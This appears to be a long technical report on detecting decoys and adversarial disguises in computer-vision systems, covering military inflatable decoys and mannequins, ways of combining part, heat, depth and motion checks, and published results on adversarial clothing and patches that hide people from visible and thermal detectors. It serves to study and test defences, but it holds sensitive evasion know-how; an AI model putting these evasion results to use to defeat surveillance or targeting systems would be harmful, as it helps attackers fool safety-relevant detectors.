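A plain inflatable tank lacks the heat of a running engine, but manufacturers now advertise decoys that imitate that heat. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* summarises an investigation by *The Daily Telegraph* into Chinese companies that supply replicas of Russian aircraft, tanks and missile launchers. According to the manufacturers' promotional material, some models imitate the thermal and radar signatures of real equipment. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) reports that the companies also sell shelters that give off heat as if they had military equipment inside.

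There is better evidence that Russian forces use inflatable decoys than that the heated ones work. TechRadar mentions that Chinese-made replicas had already been documented in Russian service, and that Russian media reported purchases worth almost $600,000 in 2021. It also puts Russian imports from China in the relevant customs category at $121.8 million or more, but that category includes camping and sports goods, so the figure doesn't show how much Russia spent on decoys. Главком's *Росія отримала нові приманки для українських дронів*, a Ukrainian report on the same investigation, notes that the claims about heat and radio signals come from the manufacturer. Nobody has independently confirmed that all the models work in combat.

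Главком also lists signs that have given Russian decoys away, including a gun barrel that seemed to be deflating and missing track marks on the ground. The missing tracks show that an object's relation to its surroundings can reveal more than the object itself. But soldiers can make false tracks, so finding tracks does not prove that a tank is real.

Some decoys imitate people. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes published photographs of pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and imitation machine guns beside roads in occupied parts of Ukraine. The article, which cites Russian and Ukrainian monitoring channels, says the likely purpose is to distract drones that identify targets with computer vision, but that there is no reliable data on whether the tactic works.

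Temperature and movement are the main ways to reject a mannequin in uniform. None of the research described here on thermal, depth and motion checks includes a controlled test of whether a system that compares parts with their temperatures can reject cardboard or dummy people. Such a test would also have to include living people standing still in thick coats, because a system could reject every mannequin by rejecting any figure that looked cool in a thermal image and did not move.

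## Combining the checks into a decision

Checks of parts, context, heat, depth and movement each expose some decoys, miss others, and sometimes wrongly suggest that a real person is a decoy. A system that uses several checks needs a rule for combining their results into one decision. The best rule depends on how common decoys are and how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

### What each error costs

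A driverless car that dismisses a real pedestrian as a picture may kill someone. Braking for a picture usually loses only a few seconds, although sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. A weapon system that wrongly accepts a target may kill people near a decoy or a civilian it has labelled as a combatant. Checks on parts and warmth don't protect the civilian, because civilians and combatants have the same body parts and warmth. A security camera has an easier task because it can send doubtful cases to a guard.

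These costs determine how sure a system should be before it treats a detection as real. If $C_{\text{person}}$ is the cost of rejecting a real person and $C_{\text{decoy}}$ the cost of accepting a decoy, accepting is cheaper on average when the probability $p$ that the detection is real satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{decoy}}}{C_{\text{decoy}} + C_{\text{person}}}$$

If hitting a pedestrian is 999 times as bad as braking for a picture, the car should brake whenever the probability $p$ of a real person is above 0.1%. If a wrong shot is 999 times as bad as holding fire, the weapon system should fire only if the probability of a lawful target, not just of a real person, is above 99.9%. Both ratios are invented, and choosing real ones is a moral and legal judgement.

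### Voting

The simplest way to combine checks is to count how many a detection passes. Suppose three checks each wrongly reject 5% of real people and catch 80% of decoys, and their errors are independent. A real person passes all three with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, and at least two with probability 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.993. For a decoy, the corresponding probabilities are 0.2³ = 0.008 and 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.104.

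| Rule | Real people kept | Decoys admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 95.0% | 20.0% |
| All three must pass | 85.7% | 0.8% |
| Two of three must pass | 99.3% | 10.4% |
| Any one must pass | 99.99% | 48.8% |

Requiring two of the three checks to pass accepts fewer decoys and rejects fewer real people than relying on a single check. Requiring all three stops nearly every decoy but rejects one real person in seven. If people and decoys are equally common, the stricter rule is worth using only when accepting a decoy is at least 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a person. If there are 99 people for every decoy, accepting a decoy has to be about 140 times as bad.

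### When one disguise defeats two checks

A uniformed mannequin beside a road has the right parts and stands in a plausible place, so it may pass a part check and a context check every time. The next table shows how such shared failures change the proportion of decoys admitted. In the middle column, two of the checks miss the same 20% of decoys. In the last column, every decoy uses a disguise that always passes two checks, so only the third can reject it.

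| Rule | Independent errors | Two checks miss the same decoys | Disguise always passes two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must pass | 0.8% | 4% | 20% |
| Two of three must pass | 10.4% | 20% | 100% |

The two-of-three rule admits every decoy that uses the disguise. The all-three rule catches no more of them than the one working check alone, yet it rejects 14.3% of real people instead of 5%. The problem in the middle column is harder to notice during development, because each check still catches 80% of decoys when tested separately. A developer has to record how often the checks fail together for each kind of decoy.

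Checks can also wrongly reject the same real people. A man in a thick coat who crouches behind a box may fail both a part check and a heat check. If those two checks wrongly reject the same 5% of people, the two-of-three rule keeps 95% of real people instead of 99.3%.

### Weighing the checks by their reliability

A vote gives a poor check as much influence as a good one. The alternative is to multiply the odds that a detection is real by a likelihood ratio for each result, as in the example of the feet under the box. For the three checks above, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 and a failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.80 = 1/16. Two passes and one failure give

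$$4.75 \times 4.75 \times \frac{1}{16} \approx 1.41$$

If real people and decoys are equally common, these results give a 59% probability that the detection is a real person. A two-of-three vote would accept the detection without showing how close the decision was. If there are 99 real people for every decoy, the same results give a probability of 99.3%.

When all the checks are equally reliable, weighing them amounts to a vote with an adjustable pass mark. The two methods differ more when one check is much more reliable than the others. If a depth check is right 99% of the time for both people and decoys, failing it divides the odds that the object is a person by 99. A flat figure that passes the other two checks then has a 19% probability of being a person, but it would still pass a two-of-three vote.

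KEMLP, the traffic sign system, learns weights of this kind from training images. But a weight learned in one setting may be wrong in another. For example, a thermal check should get little weight on a hot day. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the checks are independent. If two checks miss the same 20% of decoys, passing both should multiply the odds by about 4.5, not by the 22.6 that multiplying the ratios gives.

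### When a check has no information

When a wall hides a person's head, the head can't be checked, so the likelihood ratio for that check should normally be 1, as with the parts hidden by the box. But a head missing in plain view is a failed check, which is evidence against the object being a person.

Treating the two results alike can change the decision. In the table, the context and depth checks both passed and the starting odds are even. Only the treatment of the hidden head varies.

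| The system treats the hidden head as | Probability of a real person |
|---|---|
| A failed check | 59% |
| No information | 96% |
| A passed check | 99% |

Voting rules need an explicit instruction for handling missing information. If a rule that requires all three checks counts missing information as a failure, it rejects everyone behind a wall. If a two-of-three rule counts it as a pass, a decoy needs to pass only one of the other two checks, and 36% of decoys do. Ignoring the part check and requiring both of the others keeps 90% of real people and admits 4% of decoys.

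A likelihood ratio of 1 for a hidden head is correct only if people and decoys have their heads hidden equally often. Someone who knows that a mannequin's face is unconvincing has a reason to cover it. If 10% of real people and 40% of decoys at a site have covered faces, the covering has a likelihood ratio of 0.25. The defender may not know these rates, so requiring a minimum amount of evidence before accepting a detection is safer than assuming that hidden parts would have passed.

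### Allowing the answer "uncertain"

A system can use two thresholds to accept or reject the clear cases and return "uncertain" for anything in between. It can then request another view, a reading from another sensor or a decision from a person. The benefit depends on which cases the system sends for review. The table sorts 10,000 detections, of which 100 are decoys, by how many of the three independent checks they pass.

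| Checks passed | Real people | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,488 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,340 | 10 |
| 1 | 71 | 38 |
| 0 | 1 | 51 |

A two-of-three vote misses 72 real people. If the system instead sends detections that passed only one check to a guard, and the guard judges them correctly, it misses only one person, and the guard has 109 detections to review. Also sending the detections that passed exactly two checks would add 1,350 reviews and catch ten decoys. That might be worthwhile at a border post that expects decoys but not at an ordinary car park.

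The reviewer needs to know why a result is uncertain. Pradeep, Kant and Yu (2026), in *Enhancing Vision Language Models with Logic Reasoning for Situational Awareness*, propose logic checks that either confirm a vision-language model's output or give a reason to doubt it. A guard who knows that a figure failed the heat check can look for a coat or a cardboard edge.

The system also needs a safe action to take while it waits. A car can slow down, and a weapon system can hold its fire. Sometimes waiting provides the extra evidence. *NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone-landing system that applies written rules to possible landing sites, then checks the remaining sites over several video frames. Extra frames help with a passing shadow or a blurred image, but not with a cardboard figure in front of a fixed camera.

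### Identifying unexploded ordnance

Craioveanu, Stamatescu and Saukh (2026), in *Look, Reason, Defuse*, a workshop paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, apply part-based checks and abstention to a dangerous task. Their system helps bomb disposal specialists identify unexploded shells, grenades and other munitions. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model scores 38 visible attributes, such as tail fins or a pull ring, from 0 to 1.
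2. A consistency checker compares the scores with a knowledge graph, a structured list of which attributes each of nine classes requires or forbids. Each class gets a penalty for violations.
3. If the result is doubtful, the system asks the model again about a particular attribute.
4. The system names the class that fits best, or returns "uncertain" if that class's final penalty is greater than its number of required attributes.

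If a rare munition or a new improvised device is missing from the graph, the checker can't evaluate it, so it assigns high uncertainty. Specialists can add a description of the missing type without retraining the model. This protection is probably weaker for an unlisted device that closely resembles a listed one, because the device could satisfy the wrong description.

Two of the examples show why repeating a query is not the same as getting new evidence. In one, a model without the knowledge graph mistook a mortar bomb for a projectile. The system's top answer was "mortar bomb", but with a probability of only about 11%. A second query about the tail fins raised their score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the probability to 37%, enough for the system to give the correct answer. In the other, the object was a corroded projectile seen from a poor angle, and the system's top answer was "rocket". A second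 query about whether the rear was open also raised that score from 0.80 to 0.95, and the system became confident in the wrong answer.

The model's confidence rose by the same amount in both cases, so the increase could not separate the right answer from the wrong one. The "uncertain" rule didn't help with the projectile either. The penalty for "rocket" was 0.80 before the extra question and 0.20 afterwards, too low to trigger the rule for a class with even one required attribute. The correct class was still among the top three candidates, and Craioveanu and colleagues suggest that a specialist could notice the problem by reading the recorded attributes. They insist that a qualified person make the final decision.

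Like UnMask and ROCK, the system does not distinguish hidden parts from absent ones, because it instructs the model to give a score of 0 to any attribute that is not visible. A hidden forbidden attribute therefore counts as absent. A separate "can't tell" score would let the checker ignore that attribute.

The time this approach takes limits where it is useful. The extra questions add an average of 367 milliseconds per image, counting the images that need no extra questions. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 5 metres in that time, but the delay matters much less to a specialist examining a shell.

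### Moving to get a better view

A mobile camera can get new evidence by looking from somewhere else. Roboticists call the choice of where to look the next-best-view problem. According to Yi et al. (2026), in *Viewpoint Matters*, traditional methods choose the view that they expect to provide the most information. The information gained from an observation $o$ about a label $y$ is

$$H(y \mid b) - H(y \mid b, o)$$

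where $b$ is what the system already knows and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A figure that is equally likely to be a person or a flat board has an entropy of 1 bit. A second photograph from the same place would reduce it very little, but a view from the side could show the board's edge and remove nearly all of it.

*OA-NBV* (2026) applies the idea to finding partly hidden people in search and disaster response. The robot uses lidar to map the ground and lists the positions it can reach. It then estimates how large and how complete the person would appear from each position, given the obstructions, and moves to the one with the best view. Such a robot could go round a fir tree to see who was behind it.

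Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, used camera movement to resist adversarial patches. Their system, EAD, has one network that updates its answer by combining each new view with information from earlier views, and another that controls how the camera turns next. In the main tests, EAD took at most four steps around a computer-generated 3D face with a patch covering 8% of the image.

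Yang, Wu and colleagues later extended the system in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025). EAD chose each move for its immediate benefit and often returned to views it had already seen. The new version, REIN-EAD, learns by trial and error to plan up to 16 steps. The table gives the success rates of the strongest adaptive attacks the group tried on 100 pairs of faces. Impersonation makes the system accept one person as another, and dodging stops it from recognising someone as the same person. Local gradient smoothing, which suppresses the sharp detail typical of patches, did best among the single-view defences.

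| | Accuracy without a patch | Impersonation succeeds | Dodging succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 83.5% | 48.8% | 78.9% |
| EAD | 90.5% | 9.4% | 22.1% |
| REIN-EAD | 89.0% | 7.4% | 14.4% |

EAD succeeded partly because it moved the camera, but learning to combine the views made the largest difference. Wu and colleagues tested its components against an impersonation patch designed to work from different angles. When an ordinary face recognition model pooled views from random movements, the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time. A network trained to combine the views reduced this to 30.8%, with the movements still random. Choosing the movements reduced it to 11.3%, and training on patches of random noise reduced it to 7.2%.

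The gains were smaller in object detection. In a driving simulator, patches on billboards made a detector miss vehicles, which lowered its average precision from 46.6 to between 30.6 and 34.2, depending on the attack. EAD raised it to between 39.3 and 39.5, recovering about half of the loss. REIN-EAD was also less secure on everyday 3D objects than on faces. An adaptive attack on the objects succeeded 29.0% of the time against REIN-EAD, compared with 45.1% against the best single-view defence.

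These experiments took place in simulation, where the camera could move without delay or obstruction, and they tested patches rather than fake people. In the face tests, Yang and colleagues limited how far the camera could turn so that it couldn't succeed by moving until the patch was out of sight. A patrol robot wouldn't have that limit, and the view from behind might be the best one for exposing a cardboard figure.

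## Testing the defence against people who know how it works

PercepGuard, a structural defence that checks whether an object moves the way an object with its label should, caught at least 99.6% of attacks by people who did not know about it, but only 2.8% of those that another team designed to get past it. To measure such a defence reliably, a developer has to test it against attackers who know how it works and count its errors on real people and empty scenes.

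### A test in seven steps

These steps apply to any system that adds checks on parts, context, heat, depth or movement to an object detector.

1. State what the attacker knows and may change. For a security camera, the tester might assume that attackers have a full copy of the system and can wear or carry anything, but can't touch the camera. The size of the disguise matters too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, studied a defence that caps unusually strong signals inside a detector. Against patches of the usual size, it kept average precision above 53, compared with 37.3 for the undefended detector. Against patches 1.5 times as wide and designed to defeat it, the defence gave no significant benefit.
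2. Fix the false-alarm rate. The tester sets every version of the system to raise the same number of false alarms on the same ordinary footage. Otherwise a version can look robust simply because it reports a person more readily. In tests with decoys, the tester also fixes the share of real people that the system may reject.
3. Measure the detector without the structural checks, on people in ordinary clothes as well as on people in disguise. Detectors miss some people who aren't trying to hide, and the disguise should not get the credit for those.
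4. Attack every stage, then the whole system. An attack on the whole can fail because it has too many aims at once, while a simpler attack on the part finder succeeds. ROCK's designers, for example, tried five attacks on different parts of its calculation.
5. Remove each check in turn and design a new attack for each reduced system. Suppose attackers evade the full system in 30% of attempts, a version without the heat check in 55%, and a version without the context check in 29%. The heat check is clearly useful. The context check adds nothing against these attackers, and it may still reject real people in odd places.
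6. Test disguises that were absent from training. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, measured how often an earlier program called SAC located adversarial patches. SAC had learned from noise-like patches and found all of those. It found no more than 1.3% of the patches for five of six natural-looking designs.
7. Repeat the test outdoors with people who are free to improvise. The tester explains the system to them and lets them use whatever they can find, as the Marines did with a cardboard box. Empty boxes, mannequins and ordinary passers-by belong in the same test, so that a system can't do well by raising an alarm at everything.

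The fifth step needs new attacks because a disguise designed for one defence can be weak against another. Zhang and colleagues made clothes to defeat an adversarially trained detector, and these hid the wearer from it in 76.6% of video frames. The same clothes hid the wearer from the detector with capped signals in only 46.9% of frames, but clothes designed for a detector with no defence did so in 95.3%. A tester who tried only the first set would have underestimated the capped detector's miss rate by about half.

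### How a yes-or-no rule can make a defence look strong

A yes-or-no rule such as ROCK's linkage test gives a white-box attack no gradient to follow, so small changes that help the attack go undetected. Suppose a linkage rule accepts a person if the gap between the head and torso regions is at most 3 pixels. Widening the gap from 0 to 1 pixel brings the attack closer to success, but the rule still returns "yes", so the gradient is zero and the attack isn't directed to widen the gap further. The system then seems robust, even though a gap of 4 pixels would defeat it.

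A tester can replace the rule with a smooth approximation while designing the attack, such as

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,g-3}}$$

where $g$ is the gap in pixels. The value of $s$ falls from 0.95 at a gap of 0 to 0.88 at a gap of 1, so the attack can now measure its progress. The tester then tries the finished attack on the system with the original rule.

Several other tests can reveal the same problem:

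- Attacks that need no gradient query the system with many altered images. If they do more damage than gradient attacks, the rule was probably blocking the gradient.
- The tester can attack a similar model that lacks the rule, then try the resulting images on the defended system. These borrowed attacks should normally be weaker than direct ones. If they are stronger, the direct attacks were not working properly.
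- The tester can keep raising the perturbation budget. Accuracy should eventually fall to almost nothing, because an attacker with a large enough budget can erase the object. If accuracy levels off well above that, the attack is stuck.

ROCK passed some of these tests, since attacks that don't use gradients did less damage to it than its designers' adaptive attacks did. But passing them does not prove that a defence is sound, because the tester may have missed the best attack.

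Even without a yes-or-no rule, a defence can also look strong if the attack was designed for a different model. The adversarially trained detector in Zhang and colleagues' study missed people in only 5.5% of frames when they wore clothes designed to fool the undefended detector, but in 76.6%, as given above, when the clothes were designed to fool the trained detector itself. We can learn little from either result about people who improvise, for example by hiding under a box, because they don't use a model's gradients.

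### The first printed patches and T-shirts

In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé introduced a printed patch that a person could hold to avoid detection. Chattopadhyay and colleagues date the first adversarial T-shirt and a similar "invisibility cloak" to 2020. According to Zhang and colleagues, most physical tests of patches used only a front view, because a patch has to face the camera to work.

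Later tests of the 2019 method gave very different results. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, digitally added its patches to photographs of pedestrians. Average precision for the detector YOLOv5 fell to 13.4, on a scale where its results without patches count as 100. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, tested the method on a computer-generated person seen from many angles and distances. YOLOv5 missed the person in 12.6% of images with the patch and in 12.8% with a random, unoptimised camouflage pattern. The patch did no better than the random pattern, probably because it covered so little of the body and often faced away from the camera.

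### Clothing that hides people from current detectors

More recent attacks cover most of the body, so part of the pattern faces the camera from almost any direction. In Zhang and colleagues' main physical test, two people wearing one such outfit turned in circles 4 metres from a camera. Without a defence, Faster R-CNN missed them in 96.1% of frames. With a defence, it missed them in 64.8% to 98.4% of frames, depending on which of nine defences was used. From the front, it missed them in more than 80% of frames whatever the defence. The defences generally did best from the side, where the camera could see less of the pattern.

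Two of the nine defences, SAC and NAPGuard, gave exactly the same rates as the undefended detector for all four outfits in the study. Both are trained to find patches. The most likely explanation is that they did not recognise a whole outfit as a patch, and so changed nothing that affected the detector's results.

Wang and colleagues tested camouflage-like clothing, also from all sides. In the physical tests, the wearer evaded detection more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. In the digital tests, the detector missed the person in 95.9% of images at 3 metres and 60.8% at 9 metres. With random camouflage, the miss rate rose from 16.8% to 32.2% over the same distances, as the person became smaller in the image.

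Those control figures make the effect of distance larger than it first appears. If the detector would have missed a share $b$ of people anyway and misses a share $a$ of people in the special clothing, the share of otherwise detectable people that the clothing hides is roughly

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

This gives 95% at 3 metres and 42% at 9 metres. The formula assumes that the clothing never makes a person easier to detect.

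Adding a thermal camera has not stopped specially designed clothing from evading detectors. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, filmed five volunteers indoors and outdoors, from all sides, at 2 to 15 metres. They tested three detectors that combine visible and thermal images at different stages, and two versions of YOLOv11 that each use one kind of image. For thermal images alone, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports that clothing evaded YOLOv9 in 80.1% of indoor tests and 76.9% of outdoor ones, and that the evasion rate fell rapidly beyond 8 metres.

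The table gives the share of people that the detectors missed in the physical tests by Zhu and colleagues.

| Detector | Adversarial clothing | Ordinary clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Combines the images before detection | 73.5% | 15.2% |
| Combines features inside the network | 76.5% | 19.6% |
| Combines the two sets of detections | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| YOLOv11, visible images only | 61.2% | 9.4% |
| YOLOv11, thermal images only | 64.4% | 11.6% |

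The detectors that used two kinds of image missed more people than either version of YOLOv11. They also missed more people in ordinary clothes, and their designs differ in other ways, so the extra sensor may not be the cause. The results still show that two sensors are not enough by themselves when one outfit can affect both. The attack's average success rate fell from 99.6% in the digital tests to 71.0% in the physical ones, when the clothes had to be made and filmed.

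Attackers may not need access to the exact detector they want to evade. In Wang and colleagues' digital tests, clothing designed for YOLOv8 evaded YOLOv5 in 75.8% of images, the newer YOLO26 in 63.2%, and the differently designed FCOS in 97.2%. But in Zhu and colleagues' digital tests, clothing designed for any one of the three combined detectors evaded the pair of YOLOv11 detectors no more than 1% of the time. Clothing designed against several detectors at once evaded four other kinds of detector in 76.4% to 99.0% of images. A defender therefore can't conclude much from the failure of one outfit designed for a different detector.

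These rates depend on a strict definition of detection. Zhang and colleagues counted a person as detected only if a box labelled "person" had a confidence above 0.5 and an overlap of more than half with the correct box. A misplaced box around someone's legs would fail this test, though it might still alert a guard.

Such boxes may be common with some patterns. In digital tests by Wang and colleagues, an older patch repeated over the whole outfit reduced the detector's recall to 2.8%, so it correctly found about 3 people in 100. Its precision was 8.4%, so only about one "person" box in 12 was correct. These figures imply about 31 wrong boxes for every 100 people. A test of a security system should therefore record whether the alarm sounded as well as how accurately the detector placed its boxes.

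### PBCAT: training the detector on patches and noise

Structural checks have to compete with defences that use no knowledge of parts. One of the strongest on published figures is *PBCAT*, a form of adversarial training for object detectors from June 2025. Ordinary adversarial training uses faint noise, which is a poor match for a bold pattern on a shirt. PBCAT combines noise with visible patches. For each training image, the program does the following:

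1. It gives each object a 50% chance of receiving a patch, at a random position within the object's box. With a fixed position, the detector could learn to use the patch as a clue to where the box should be.
2. It divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half where changes would increase the detector's loss most.
3. It alters the pixels in those squares by up to 64/255 and adds noise of up to 4/255 to the whole image.
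4. It adjusts the detector so that it finds the objects despite these changes.

The training aims to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_p,\,\delta_g} L\big(f_\theta(x + M\odot\delta_p + \delta_g),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the detector with adjustable values $\theta$, $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct boxes and labels. $\delta_p$ is the patch, $M$ selects the squares that the program keeps, and $\delta_g$ is the noise. The attacker's part of the formula makes the loss $L$ as large as possible, and training makes that worst case, averaged over the images, as small as possible.

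The table compares Faster R-CNN's average precision at detecting people. All the attacks were digital, and the attacker knew the defence. AdvTexture is clothing with a repeating pattern, AdvCaT is clothing that resembles camouflage, and Jedi is a program that finds and fills in patches.

| Defence | No attack | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
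| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training with noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lost less than 1 point on unaltered photographs and did much better against clothing than the other defences, although it had never trained on clothing. The noise was essential, since a detector trained on patches alone scored 35.4 against patches and below 2 against both kinds of clothing, much the same as with no defence. Making the training patches twice as wide did not help, perhaps because they obscured too much of the person for the detector to learn anything.

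The results varied with the detector's design. FCOS trained with PBCAT scored 55.1 against AdvTexture but only 26.0 against AdvCaT. DN-DETR, which uses a transformer, scored 16.8 against AdvTexture and 56.8 against AdvCaT.

The scores may also depend on how strong the attack is. The adversarial training with noise in the table comes from an earlier study, and Zhang and colleagues attacked a Faster R-CNN from that study. The pattern on their clothing did not have to repeat or look like camouflage, so they could optimise it more freely, and the detector's average precision fell to 6.0. *PBCAT* does not include that attack, which might also lower PBCAT's own scores of 60.2 and 56.4.

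The physical evidence for PBCAT is limited to four videos from the makers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT, in which the PBCAT detector found the wearers in most frames. There are no exact detection rates, and nobody had designed the clothes to defeat PBCAT. *PBCAT* argues that digital tests are sufficient because printing and filming normally weaken an attack. That is reasonable for a particular pattern, but defences may not keep the same ranking outdoors. Jedi had the best digital score of the nine defences against Zhang and colleagues' final outfit, but came fifth in the physical test.

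### PAD: finding the patch and removing it

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and cleans the image first. PAD relies on two properties of most patches: their content has little relation to their surroundings, and their image quality often differs from that of the rest of the picture.

The first property can be measured with mutual information, which is how much knowing one region reduces uncertainty about another:

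$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A\mid B)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about region $A$, and $H(A\mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains once region $B$ is known. Suppose a small window of the image that shows brick wall has an uncertainty of 6 bits, which falls to 4 once the program has examined the window beside it, so the two share 2 bits. If the neighbouring window lies on a patch, the uncertainty might fall only to 5.8, so they share 0.2 bits. To measure the second property, PAD compresses the image again at different quality settings and records how much each area changes.

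PAD gives the two measures equal weight and marks the most suspicious areas. It then uses Segment Anything, the outlining model, to find their exact edges, and fills the suspected patches with black. It needs no training on patches. The next table gives average precision on pedestrian photographs with digitally added patches. The figures for each type of patch are averages over the two to six designs that Jing and colleagues tested.

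| Type of patch | Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN with PAD | YOLOv5s | YOLOv5s with PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| Noise | 28.2 | 96.3 | 44.4 | 93.5 |
| Printable | 55.9 | 87.1 | 38.4 | 84.1 |
| Natural-looking | 65.2 | 83.5 | 34.8 | 62.9 |

PAD was least effective against patches that look like ordinary pictures. For one of these designs, it located only 31% of the patches and raised average precision by no more than 8 points on either detector.

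Jing and colleagues also used photographs of printed patches. In a public collection where the patches make a detector report objects that aren't there, PAD reduced the attack's success rate to 2.27%. In their own set of 1,100 photographs of people holding patches, PAD outperformed Jedi and SAC. They had chosen photographs in which the attacks worked relatively well, which makes the test harder for the defence but a poor guide to how often patches succeed in practice. Their main tests did not include an attacker who knew about PAD and designed a patch to match its surroundings.

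Clothing is harder for this method to handle than a patch. Zhu and colleagues tested eight defences, including PAD, against their visible-thermal clothing, and the evasion rate was still at least 70%. Even if PAD found the whole outfit, blacking it out would leave a head, hands and feet around a black shape, which an ordinary detector may not recognise as a person.

### Whether knowledge of parts does better

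A part-based detector might do better with the blacked-out outfit, since it could treat the black area as something blocking the view and detect the person from the head and feet. None of the clothing studies described here tested this. *PBCAT* compares its method with twelve other defences, and Zhang and colleagues tested nine. Neither list includes a part-based detector, although two of the researchers behind PBCAT had helped to design ROCK.

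Researchers have compared the two approaches only on easier problems. In those tests, the compositional network resisted digital patches much better than an adversarially trained classifier did, but training a detector on part labels barely helped it against digital attacks.

The evidence therefore doesn't show which approach is better for finding people in adversarial clothing. A fair test would compare a detector trained with PBCAT to the same detector with a part check added, set both to the same false-alarm rate, and design new clothing to fool each one. If the part check made no difference, the developer could leave it out and avoid its errors on people who are partly hidden.

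### What a small trial can show

Physical tests are slow, so many include only a few attempts. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of evading the defence and the attempts are independent, the probability of eight evasions in eight attempts is $p^8$. This is 5% when $p$ is about 0.69, so such a result puts the evasion rate above about 69% with 95% confidence.

The Marines' attempts were not independent, because the Marines had trained the same system, played the same game and could copy one another's ideas, and some worked in pairs. If their eight successes provided only as much evidence as four independent ones, the lower limit would be 47%. Even that figure would apply only to that prototype in that traffic circle.

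A run of failed evasions is just as easy to overrate. If nobody evades the system in $n$ independent attempts, the highest evasion rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts without an evasion | Evasion rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A system that accepts 30 real people in a row could still be rejecting one in ten.

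Small trials are even less reliable for comparing conditions. Yan and colleagues tested a printed patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at three viewing angles, with 20 trials for each combination. They report that it worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres. Suppose the patch succeeded in 18 of 20 trials at one distance and 14 of 20 at another. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 24% of the time even if distance had no effect. The distances are also too short to represent most security cameras.

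Video can make a trial look larger than it is. All the main physical rates in Zhang and colleagues' study are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each comes from 128 frames. The frames show only two people, and consecutive views of the same person in the same clothes tend to give the same result. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent observations as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

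where $n$ is the number of frames, $m$ is the number of frames per person, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results for one person are, from 0 to 1. With 64 frames per person and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the 128 frames are worth about 18 independent ones. With a $\rho$ of 0.5, they are worth about 4.

That is still enough to distinguish 5.5% from 76.6%, at least for those two people, but not to rank defences whose rates differ by a few points. Zhu and colleagues had a larger sample of 5,220 image pairs from 116 videos, but only five volunteers. Adding people, places and kinds of disguise would strengthen such a study more than adding frames.

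### Patterns on military vehicles

Armed forces are interested in the same methods. *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* (Piner and Motes, 2021) describes a request to a US defence information centre for ways to defeat an adversary's automatic target recognition. The centre's experts compiled options that included strong light, masking and specialised images. The published notice gives no measurements of how well they work.

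A photograph of a Russian vehicle painted in a high-contrast pattern would have the same limitation. It could show that the crew expected some benefit, but not whether the paint affected a detector. If the vehicle survived, the reason might be electronic jamming, bad weather or luck. None of the studies of patches and clothing described above tested such a pattern on a military vehicle. Their success rates can't be transferred to one, because the researchers optimised their patterns against particular person detectors.

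Measuring the effect would require taking images of the same vehicle with and without the pattern, at the same distances and against the same backgrounds, then running several detectors on them at the same false-alarm rate. The test should also include human drone operators, since a bold pattern that confuses a detector could make the vehicle easier for a person to see.
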